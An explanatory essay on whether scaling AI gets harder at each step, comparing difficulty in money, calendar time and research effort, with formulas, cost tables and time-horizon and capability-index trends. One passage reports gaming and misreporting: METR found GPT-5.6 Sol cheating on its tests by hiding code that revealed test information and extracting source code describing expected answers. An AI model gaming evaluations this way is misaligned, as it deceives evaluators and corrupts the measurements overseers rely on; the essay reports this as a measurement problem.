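# Does scaling AI get harder at each step? Difficulty measured against time and against capital

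## What it means to say that scaling gets harder at each step

Scaling an AI model means improving it by making it larger, training it on more data and using more computation. Until about 2020 most AI researchers looked for progress in new designs and thought it simplistic to rely on size alone. Since then companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have built a series of larger systems, which have become much more capable and more expensive. A number of researchers argue that each further improvement is harder to get than the last, and some hold that difficulty grows faster than capability. People use "harder" to make several different claims, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

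### How developers scale a model

A language model is a program that predicts text one small piece at a time. It contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units, and the model's parameters are the numbers that record how strongly those units are connected. Veronika Samborska, in Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), compares parameters to knobs that training turns until the model handles its material well. Developers measure training data in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, with about four tokens to every three English words. They measure compute, the arithmetic needed to train or run the model, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

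Parameters, data and compute have to grow together. More text contains more to learn, and a model needs more parameters to hold what it learns. In the simplest designs, every parameter takes part in processing every token, so training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on about 4 billion tokens and GPT-4 (2023) on almost 13 trillion, according to Our World in Data. Training compute rose from about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 to 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, according to *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord.

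Developers spend this compute on pre-training, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this phase takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In RL, which comes later, the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check grades the attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned the reward. RL suits mathematics and programming because a machine can check the answers. Inference is running the finished model. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference at every use.

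Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate working before they answer, have shifted the balance between these phases because the working takes compute. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from techniques applied after pre-training and from extra compute when models are used. "Scaling" can therefore mean spending more on pre-training, RL or inference, and a finding about pre-training need not hold for the other two.

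Developers also learn to get more out of the same compute. In the Forethought essay, Ord used estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI, that training compute grows by a factor of 4 a year and the saving from better algorithms by a factor of 3. On these estimates, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grows by a factor of 12 a year. Bengio and colleagues give yearly factors of about 5 for compute and 2 to 6 for algorithms, so effective compute might be growing by a factor of 10 to 30 a year.

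### Logarithmic axes and doubling times

Numbers like these are hard to show on an ordinary chart. If a bar ten centimetres tall stood for GPT-4's compute, GPT-2's bar would be a fiftieth of a millimetre high. On a logarithmic axis, multiplying by the same factor always covers the same distance, so the gap between 1 and 10 is as wide as the gap between 100 and 1,000. Exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, appears as a straight line when the horizontal axis is time and the vertical axis is logarithmic. A line that bends upward shows growth faster than exponential.

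A quantity that multiplies by *g* each year has a doubling time of log 2 / log *g* years. Our World in Data reports that training compute has doubled about every six months since 2010, which is a factor of 4 a year. The computing speed that a dollar of chips buys has doubled about every two and a half years, a factor of roughly 1.3 a year. Cheaper chips account for a small part of the growth, and larger budgets and longer training runs had to supply the rest, a factor of about 3 a year.

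A logarithmic axis can also make diminishing returns look like steady progress. When OpenAI presented o1, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, it plotted the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest for strong school pupils against the compute used, and the points rose in a nearly straight line. The accuracy axis was linear and the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by the same factor. In the Forethought essay, Ord comments that the smooth line shows severe diminishing returns.

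### Three strengths of the claim

A step here is a fixed gain in capability on some stated measure. If we record what each successive step requires, "it gets harder at each step" can describe three quite different series.

| Claim | Cost of steps 1 to 4 | Factor from each step to the next | On a logarithmic cost axis | Step 5, if the pattern holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising cost | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.33 | Flattens | 5 |
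| Steady multiplication | 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 10, 10, 10 | Straight line | 10,000 |
| Compounding difficulty | 1, 10, 200, 8,000 | 10, 20, 40 | Bends upward | 640,000 |

Rising cost means only that each step costs more than the one before, which is true of many undertakings. Under steady multiplication, each step costs a fixed multiple of the one before. If that multiple is 10, the fourth step costs about nine times as much as the first three together, but a developer whose budget grows tenfold between steps can keep up for as long as that growth continues. Under compounding difficulty, the multiple itself rises. If it goes from 10 to 20 to 40, the same developer can pay for the second step but then falls behind, because the third step costs 20 times as much as the second and the fourth costs 40 times as much as the third. Only this last pattern matches the idea that difficulty outruns capability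 at an ever-increasing rate.

It takes at least three successive costs on the same scale to tell steady multiplication from compounding difficulty, because two costs give only one factor and can't show whether that factor is rising. Much of the evidence that people cite falls short of this. Bengio and colleagues write that developers will need ever-larger investments to keep capabilities improving at the same rate, which is consistent with every row of the table. The cost of training the most advanced language models has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, a Hindustan Times opinion article. That factor is constant per year, but finding the cost per step also requires knowing how many steps the money bought each year.

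Ord's examples mostly support steady multiplication. Each GPT model took about 70 times the compute of its predecessor, and the factor did not rise. According to the Forethought figures, it was 75 from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 67 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord comes closest to describing compounding difficulty in a remark about the 2022 Chinchilla paper on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. Under a power law, every halving of the error takes the same multiple of compute. Ord reads the paper's curve as showing that better models need more compute than a power law predicts. On that reading, if each step halves the error, the factor rises from one step to the next.

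Readers easily mistake the weaker claim for the stronger one, partly because "exponential" means "faster and faster" in everyday speech. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online exchange with Ord, a commenter took him to imply that the push from scaling would be half as important for the next generation of models, a quarter as important for the one after, and so on. Ord agreed that he did not have a constant-factor slowdown in mind, but he gave no alternative formula. He wrote that pre-training, RL and inference each have their own dynamics, and that nobody knows whether a new way of scaling will turn up. His rough guess was that scaling would be perhaps half as big a deal from now on. This forecast of slower progress could be right even if no cost series ever showed a rising factor.

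### Why a step has to be a step in capability

If each step is defined as a tenfold rise in compute, then the compute used at successive steps rises as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 by definition. This series cannot show that scaling became harder, because it would be the same whether each model was twice as capable as the last or the final two were indistinguishable.

The GPT comparison partly has this problem, because OpenAI chose how much compute to use for GPT-4. The factor of 70 therefore reflects that choice as much as the difficulty of the step. It would measure difficulty only if GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by as much as GPT-3 improved on GPT-2, and the Forethought essay describes both leaps only as very perceptible. If the later leap was larger, the compute needed for a fixed gain rose by less than a factor of 70, and if it was smaller, by more.

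Getting ten times the compute can itself become harder when chips get more expensive or data centres take longer to build. These obstacles add to the time and money needed for a step in capability, but working out how much they add requires knowing how many tenfold increases in compute the step takes.

Whether scaling gets harder at each step also depends on how capability is measured. Suppose capability means time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, and suppose each doubling of the horizon costs ten times as much as the last. Models with horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours then cost 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units, so cost grows by the same factor at each step. If each additional hour counts as a step instead, the same developer's costs for horizons of 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours are about 1, 10, 38 and 100. Cost still rises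 at each step, but the factor falls from 10 to 3.8 to 2.6. A claim that scaling is compounding in difficulty is therefore incomplete without a measure of capability.

Scaling laws predict technical error, so they do not settle which measure to use. Bengio and colleagues describe them as empirical regularities that have held across six orders of magnitude of model size but may break down beyond the range observed so far. They also point to GPT-4.5, which improved about as much as the scaling laws implied but which OpenAI discontinued. Reducing a model's prediction error can cost a very different amount from making it more useful to customers.

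### Money, calendar time and research effort

People can agree on what counts as a step and still misunderstand each other about its difficulty, because one may measure it in dollars, another in years, and a third in researchers' work.

In the Forethought essay, Ord grants that AI progress is impressive when measured against time but denies that it is when measured against compute or money. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accepts nearly the same relationship between resources and progress. In *Three Observations*, a blog post from February 2025, he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", which means that each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying resources by about the same factor. Altman nonetheless sees no reason for investment to stop growing soon, because he thinks the economic value of each equal gain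 rises faster than exponentially. Ord allows that this might be true. They disagree mostly about how much the gains are worth, so a better estimate of the resources they require would not settle the disagreement.

Altman's other reason for optimism is that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report, has since given better measurements that support him. Across five benchmarks, the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. But this is the cost of repeating an old step, which can fall while the next step gets more expensive. Ord's point about algorithms shows why. If better methods make all training three times cheaper, costs of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 become 0.33, 3.3, 33 and 333, and each step still costs ten times as much as the one before it.

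Falling prices do help a developer who measures difficulty in calendar time. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, bases its case against pessimism on this. Algorithms improve about 3 times a year and hardware about 1.4 times, which together multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years on the same budget. If both trends last, a developer could take one step every 1.6 years indefinitely. That is a big assumption, because finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of compute.

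Others expect the difficulty to appear as delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts that each further tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute will add a year to its lead time, the interval between planning a project and putting it to use. Here a step is a tenfold increase in compute, and difficulty is measured in years. A shortage of money can also slow scaling. *Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, estimates that compute now grows 3.55 times a year and would grow 1.4 times a year from cheaper hardware alone. If funding stopped growing in 2028, matching the increase from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

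Other sceptics measure difficulty by research productivity, the rate of improvement divided by the research effort that goes into it. Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that improving AI "faces diminishing returns at every step", and would do so even if AI systems did all the research. He finds that running many copies of a model in parallel gets through a list of problems sooner but does much less to increase the difficulty of the problems they can solve.

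These measures can follow different trends within a single company. A developer might take one step in capability every year, pay 3.5 times as much for each step as for the last, and double its research staff annually to do it. Each step would take no longer than the one before, but its cost would keep rising and the developer's research productivity would halve every year. A claim that scaling has or hasn't become harder for this developer is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of the three measures it uses.

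## Difficulty measured against capital and difficulty measured against time

Toby Ord's contrast between progress over time and progress per unit of resources depends on how fast developers have raised their spending. In the Forethought essay he calls the yearly quadrupling of infrastructure an amazing logistical achievement, but he counts it as a cost rather than a benefit. Using the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, he finds that the compute required grows as the 20th power of a model's accuracy, which he defines as the inverse of its error. Halving the error therefore takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. By his account, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, were impressed by these laws anyway because a large company could afford to spend thousands of times more than anyone had spent on a machine-learning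 experiment.

Capability can improve at a steady pace even when every step costs more than the last, as long as spending rises quickly enough. A short formula relates the cost of each step to the pace of improvement, but the result depends on which kind of spending we put into it.

### Which sum counts as capital

The cost of a training run, a laboratory's total research budget and the value of the chips it uses are very different amounts. Epoch AI estimates the cost of a run by multiplying the hours that chips spend on it by their depreciated cost and adding an allowance for networking and energy. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments, basic research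 and generating synthetic data. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of the equivalent spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

The chips and the buildings that house them cost even more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had about 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024, which would cost roughly $23 billion at that price. OpenAI rents most of this capacity, so other companies put up the capital and OpenAI pays them over time.

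These sums also grow at different rates. The cost of a frontier training run has risen 3.5-fold a year since 2020, while Epoch AI reports that total compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. A laboratory can make spending on its final run grow faster than its budget by giving that run a larger share, but a share that starts at 10% can rise at most tenfold. It can also use the same chips for longer. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have grown 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and expects them to reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that probably don't make economic sense. In the formula below, spending means the cost of one training run.

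### The time and cost of a step

Suppose that each step in capability needs *k* times the effective compute of the one before. Each year, spending grows by a factor *s*, price-performance (the compute that a dollar buys) by a factor *h*, and the efficiency of algorithms by a factor *a*. Effective compute then grows by *s* × *h* × *a* a year. After *T* years it has grown by that product raised to the power *T*, and the step is complete when the result equals *k*. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for *T* gives

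*T* = ln *k* / (ln *s* + ln *h* + ln *a*)

Over those *T* years, spending grows by a factor of *s* to the power *T*, so each step costs that many times as much as the last. If *k*, *s*, *h* and *a* stay constant, every step takes the same time and multiplies the cost by the same factor.

Suppose each step multiplies effective compute by *k* = 100, physical compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, and a step takes about 1.85 years. If chips account for a factor of 1.4 in the annual growth of physical compute, spending has to grow 2.86-fold a year, so each step costs about 7 times as much as the last. A developer who starts with a $500 million run would need $3.5 billion for the first step, about $24 billion for the second and about $170 billion for the third, all within 5.6 years.

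If spending stops growing, *s* equals 1 and a step takes about 3.2 years. The next run then costs the same as the last one, because cheaper chips and better algorithms supply the whole factor of 100. Chips and algorithms together give a 4.2-fold gain each year, so a developer who waits *t* years pays 100 / 4.2ᵗ times the cost of the previous run. Taking the step immediately would cost 100 times as much, taking it after one year 24 times, and after 1.85 years 7 times.

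These rates are round numbers chosen for illustration. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute has grown 5-fold and training cost 3.5-fold per year since 2020, and that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold per year since 2023. Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less certain, and the result varies greatly across the range of 2 to 6 given by Bengio and colleagues.

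| Rates used, with *k* = 100 | *s* | *h* | *a* | Years per step | Cost of each step relative to the last | Years per step if spending is flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 2.86 | 1.4 | 3 | 1.85 | 7 | 3.2 |
| Current, slow algorithms | 3.5 | 1.49 | 2 | 2.0 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Current, middling algorithms | 3.5 | 1.49 | 3 | 1.7 | 8 | 3.1 |
| Current, fast algorithms | 3.5 | 1.49 | 6 | 1.3 | 5 | 2.1 |

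The gain from chips is also uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With spending and algorithms at the table's middle rates, a step would take 1.9 years in the slow period and 1.5 in the fast one. The estimate uses purchase prices and the peak speeds listed by chip makers, so a company that rents may do worse. Epoch AI reports that rents per chip-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply.

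### Whether algorithms would keep improving on a flat budget

The formula assumes that algorithms improve each year without using any compute. In practice, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use the same chips as training. If a developer's compute grows more slowly, *a* may fall along with *s*, and the 3.2-year figure would then be far too short.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, consider an extreme case in which compute for experiments is the only resource that drives algorithmic progress. They use a standard economic model of research, in which progress depends on the resources that go into it and on how much harder ideas become to find. After an initial adjustment, algorithmic efficiency grows at a constant multiple of the rate at which experiment compute grows. Halving the growth rate of compute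 therefore eventually halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency too, so progress as a whole runs at half speed.

In the worked example, compute grows 4-fold a year while algorithms improve 3-fold. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year and, under Whitfill and colleagues' assumption, algorithms would improve only about 1.3-fold. A step would then take about 7.6 years instead of 3.2.

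*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that repeating the compute growth of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years on a flat budget. This counts only physical compute, so the time needed to repeat the growth in effective compute depends on the same assumption. If algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year however fast compute grew, developers could match those six years of effective compute growth in about 10 years. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, they would need the full 22.

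Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays the arrival of an AI system that completes month-long software tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For a success rate of 80%, the delay is seven years.

They acknowledge that their central assumption is contestable. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional hardware. In an appendix they add human researchers to the model as a second input. If growth in the number of researchers slows along with growth in compute, the result barely changes, but if it continues at its old rate, algorithmic progress slows less. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the study behind the time-horizon measure, makes a milder forecast, in which limits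 on compute slow progress "somewhat" and extra investment in algorithms partly makes up for it. The disagreement is about how far researchers' work, or the work of AI systems that replace them, can substitute for experiments.

A flat budget could take a while to noticeably affect the capabilities of new models. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress responds to a change in compute growth within months, or slightly longer during a slowdown. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if companies froze both compute and hiring, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

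Some algorithms bring larger gains at larger scale, which also ties *a* to compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient error threshold, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Someone who measured the transformer's advantage each year on ever-larger models would therefore record steady algorithmic progress even if nobody had invented anything new. The largest models in the study had about 29 million parameters, so applying the result to frontier systems takes a very long extrapolation.

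### Whether each step needs the same multiple of compute

The formula also assumes that *k* stays fixed. If difficulty compounds, *k* rises, but *T* rises much more slowly because it depends on the logarithm of *k*. Suppose that successive steps need 100, 200 and 400 times the compute of the step before, with the other rates as in the worked example. The steps take 1.85, 2.1 and 2.4 years, while the cost multiplies by 7, 9 and nearly 13. A steady pace of improvement is therefore weak evidence against compounding difficulty, especially if developers raise their spending faster when a step is harder.

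Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *k* is constant on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose developers kept the training algorithms nearly the same and varied the compute. If a step is a doubling of time horizon, a constant *k* should put the models on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained about 91% of the variation within each series. However, the line flattened at the top, which would mean that the largest models needed a larger multiple of compute for each doubling.

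Part of the flattening may come from Meta training all the Llama models on the same text, which left the biggest with too little data for its size. After Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, the shared slope accounted for 95%. They do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and they inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

Estimates of *k* and *a* also depend on each other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that if extra compute does little to raise capability, better algorithms must account for more of the observed improvement. Different pairs of values can therefore fit the same history but imply different futures. If compute grows 4-fold a year, a pace of one step every 1.85 years fits both *k* = 100 with *a* = 3 and *k* = 28 with *a* = 1.5 equally well. On a flat budget, a step would take 3.2 years with the first pair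 and 4.5 years with the second. The lower value of *a* is plausible, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a factor of nearly 5,000 to compute growth and only 7.5 to algorithmic improvements that developers share, or about 1.5 for every fivefold rise in compute.

Finally, the formula leaves out the time it takes to turn money into compute. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, longer than the 1.85-year step in the example, so a developer would have to commit to the hardware for one step before seeing the results of the previous one. A constant delay makes every step later by the same amount, so the delay would lengthen the interval between steps only if it grew.

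### Lu's relative-loss equation

*The Race to Efficiency* (Chien-Ping Lu, 2025) adds time to the scaling laws. In an ordinary scaling law, a model's loss (its prediction error) is proportional to compute raised to the power −κ. For language models κ is about 0.048, close to the one-twentieth in Ord's example. Lu asks what happens to the loss if a developer keeps training year after year while efficiency improves.

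In Lu's model, efficiency is the compute obtained from a given amount of electric power in a given time, and it doubles γ times a year. Better chips, software and algorithms all contribute to γ. Power stays constant, and the unit of compute is what the developer gets in the first year. Adding up all the compute from the following *t* years and putting the total into the scaling law gives the loss as a fraction of its starting value:

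*R*(*t*) = (1 + (2^(γ*t*) − 1) / (γ ln 2))^(−κ)

If efficiency never improves, the expression in the outer brackets reduces to 1 + *t*, because each year adds the same amount of compute. In Lu's example, a developer trains on 100,000 chips for a year, reaches a loss of 1.0 and wants to cut it to 0.68, where the model gives the right token a probability of about 50%. This takes roughly 3,000 times the original compute, so the developer could run the same chips for 3,000 years or buy 300 million chips and finish in one. Another cut of the same proportion would multiply the compute by 3,000 again.

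Improving efficiency greatly shortens the wait. With γ = 0.5, a doubling every two years as in Moore's law for transistors, the developer reaches the target in about 20 years. Lu also compares a developer with 150,000 chips and γ = 2 to one with 10,000 chips and γ = 3, and both reach it in about five years. The smaller cluster keeps up only because its efficiency improves eightfold each year. Lu describes γ = 3 as tripling every year, but in the equation it means three doublings.

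Once γ*t* is large, Lu's equation gives the same answer as the time-per-step formula with flat spending. The fixed multiple of compute needed to cut loss by a fixed proportion corresponds to *k*, and the yearly efficiency gain of 2^γ corresponds to *h* × *a*. The worked example's 4.2-fold yearly gain is equivalent to a γ of about 2.1, which is enough for Lu's γ = 2 scenario with flat spending but well short of the eightfold gain that γ = 3 requires. Even the slower scenario depends on algorithms improving 3-fold a year on a flat budget, an assumption that Whitfill and colleagues reject. Lu supports a γ of about 2 with Nvidia's claim of a 45,000-fold gain in energy efficiency over eight years, but that is a manufacturer's figure for running models, and the equation describes training them.

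Lu has not tested the equation against the history of real models and calls for others to do so. The equation covers only training, and its timetable is a best case because it assumes that developers always balance model size and data in the best way. It also lets loss fall towards zero. Gundlach and colleagues instead subtract an irreducible error before fitting their scaling laws, because even a perfect model could not fully predict the next token. With such a floor, each equal proportional cut in total loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before, so the later steps would take longer than Lu's equation predicts.

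## Progress against time: whether the steps are taking longer

The time-per-step formula and Lu's equation predict how long a step takes. Checking them against history requires dates and a unit of capability. The dates are easy to find, but AI capability has no natural unit like metres or degrees.

### One series, three speeds

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly. A year later its successor answers 99%, and a year after that the next model answers 99.9%.

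| Unit | Start | After one year | After two years | How progress looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | Slowing: a gain of 9 points, then 0.9 |
| Errors per 1,000 questions | 100 | 10 | 1 | Steady: a tenfold cut each year |
| Questions answered per error | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Speeding up: a gain of 90, then 900 |

All three rows hold the same information and rank the models in the same order. Converting one row into another stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. A test that only ranks models therefore can't show whether the second year brought more progress than the first. The date on which a model first reached 99% is the same in every row, but whether the step from 90% to 99% is as large as the step from 99% to 99.9% depends on the unit.

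A sudden change of pace is better evidence of a real change than a gentle curve is, as long as the test itself doesn't change abruptly at the same level of capability. If progress on one scale suddenly speeds up on a certain date, it also suddenly speeds up on any smooth rescaling, because a smooth function has no sharp bend that could cancel the one in the data.

One reason to prefer a scale is that its units mean something outside AI testing. Human working time is one candidate, since employers buy work by the hour. This choice is still debatable, because the time people need seems to grow roughly exponentially with difficulty. An adult can recall an answer from the times table in a second, but might need weeks with textbooks to solve a problem that takes a doctoral student an hour. Steady progress through harder problems could therefore show up as repeated doublings of human time.

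Progress could also be measured in money. For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents (models that use tools and work through a task over many steps) for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These answers express the agents' value in terms a company already uses, but one survey cannot show how fast that value is rising.

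### How METR builds its time horizon

The best-known measure in human working time comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of more than a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can check the result of each task.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then has an AI agent attempt every task six times. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success *P* to the task's length *t*:

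*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β describes how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β), or a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1. As long as β stays constant, both horizons double in the same time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Stringing short tasks together doesn't lengthen the horizon, since METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour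 task done a thousand times.

The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert who already knows the code would need.

### How fast the horizon has doubled

The doubling time depends heavily on the period.

| Period and source | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
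| 2019 to 2025, refitted in January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, as of January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Later readings | About 4 months | 8-fold |

The three January 2026 values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks. METR didn't retest the oldest models on the larger set, so the long trend combines those models' old results with the new ones. That trend includes the fast growth since 2024, so the doublings before 2024 probably took longer than 196 days.

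The four-month estimates come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), which gives 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, and from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). They aren't directly comparable with the 89-day figure, so the difference may not be a slowdown. The institute used a different success rate, and in March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. At a doubling every four months, a 20% reduction equals less than six weeks of progress.

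New models also exceeded the old trend. Early in 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A METR staff member calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In May, METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

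### Why the horizon has become hard to read

That estimate is also near the limit of what the suite can measure. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because few of its tasks are that long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. METR later added longer tasks, but of the 31 that take eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the other 26. If those estimates are too high, the newest models' horizons are too high as well, and the recent doublings look faster than they were.

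The uncertainty in a single model's measurement can span more than a year of progress. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts, so the result is weak evidence of either faster or slower progress.

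Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 could come from the suite, which combines a set of short software tasks with longer tasks from other collections. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady improvement will seem to speed up when models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. This would be the exception to the rule about sudden breaks, because the change would be in the measurement. There are too few models on either side of the break to rule this out.

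METR has since extended the suite, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

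The open-ended tasks show why progress in judgement is harder to plot. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades rank the models, as the table of error rates does, but don't measure the gaps between them, so we can't tell whether models improved more or less than in the year before. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

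### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids dependence on a single suite by combining many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, treats a model's score on a benchmark as the result of a contest between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

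Here α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Models with scores on different benchmarks can then be compared on one scale, because other models have scores on both.

The curve determines what counts as an equal step. On a benchmark with α = 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as much as going from 50% to 73% or from 73% to 88%. Going from 90% to 99% is a step of 2.4, and going from 99% to 99.9% is a step of 2.3, so this scale matches the row that shows steady progress. Epoch AI then shifts and stretches the result so that GPT-5 scores 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with a score of 165 isn't 10% more capable than GPT-5.

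According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Progress has stayed close to the new rate. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points higher than GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier, a gain of about 15 points a year.

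Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR tested, a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. A gain of that size took about seven and a half months before April 2024 and has taken about four since. Steady progress on the ECI and exponential growth in time horizon therefore describe much the same improvement.

Their agreement on the change in 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems. Developers introduced reasoning models that year, and researchers wrote many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, areas that suit these models. If the new benchmarks favour the new models, the index could rise faster without a matching rise in general ability. A single score can also hide differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude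 Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Had Epoch AI collected more software tests and fewer mathematics tests, their overall ranking might have been reversed.

### Benchmarks that fill up

A benchmark can measure progress only while models neither fail nor solve almost all of its problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench. The next model can gain at most two points on the first and none on the second, so progress measured by these scores would appear to stop even if models kept improving.

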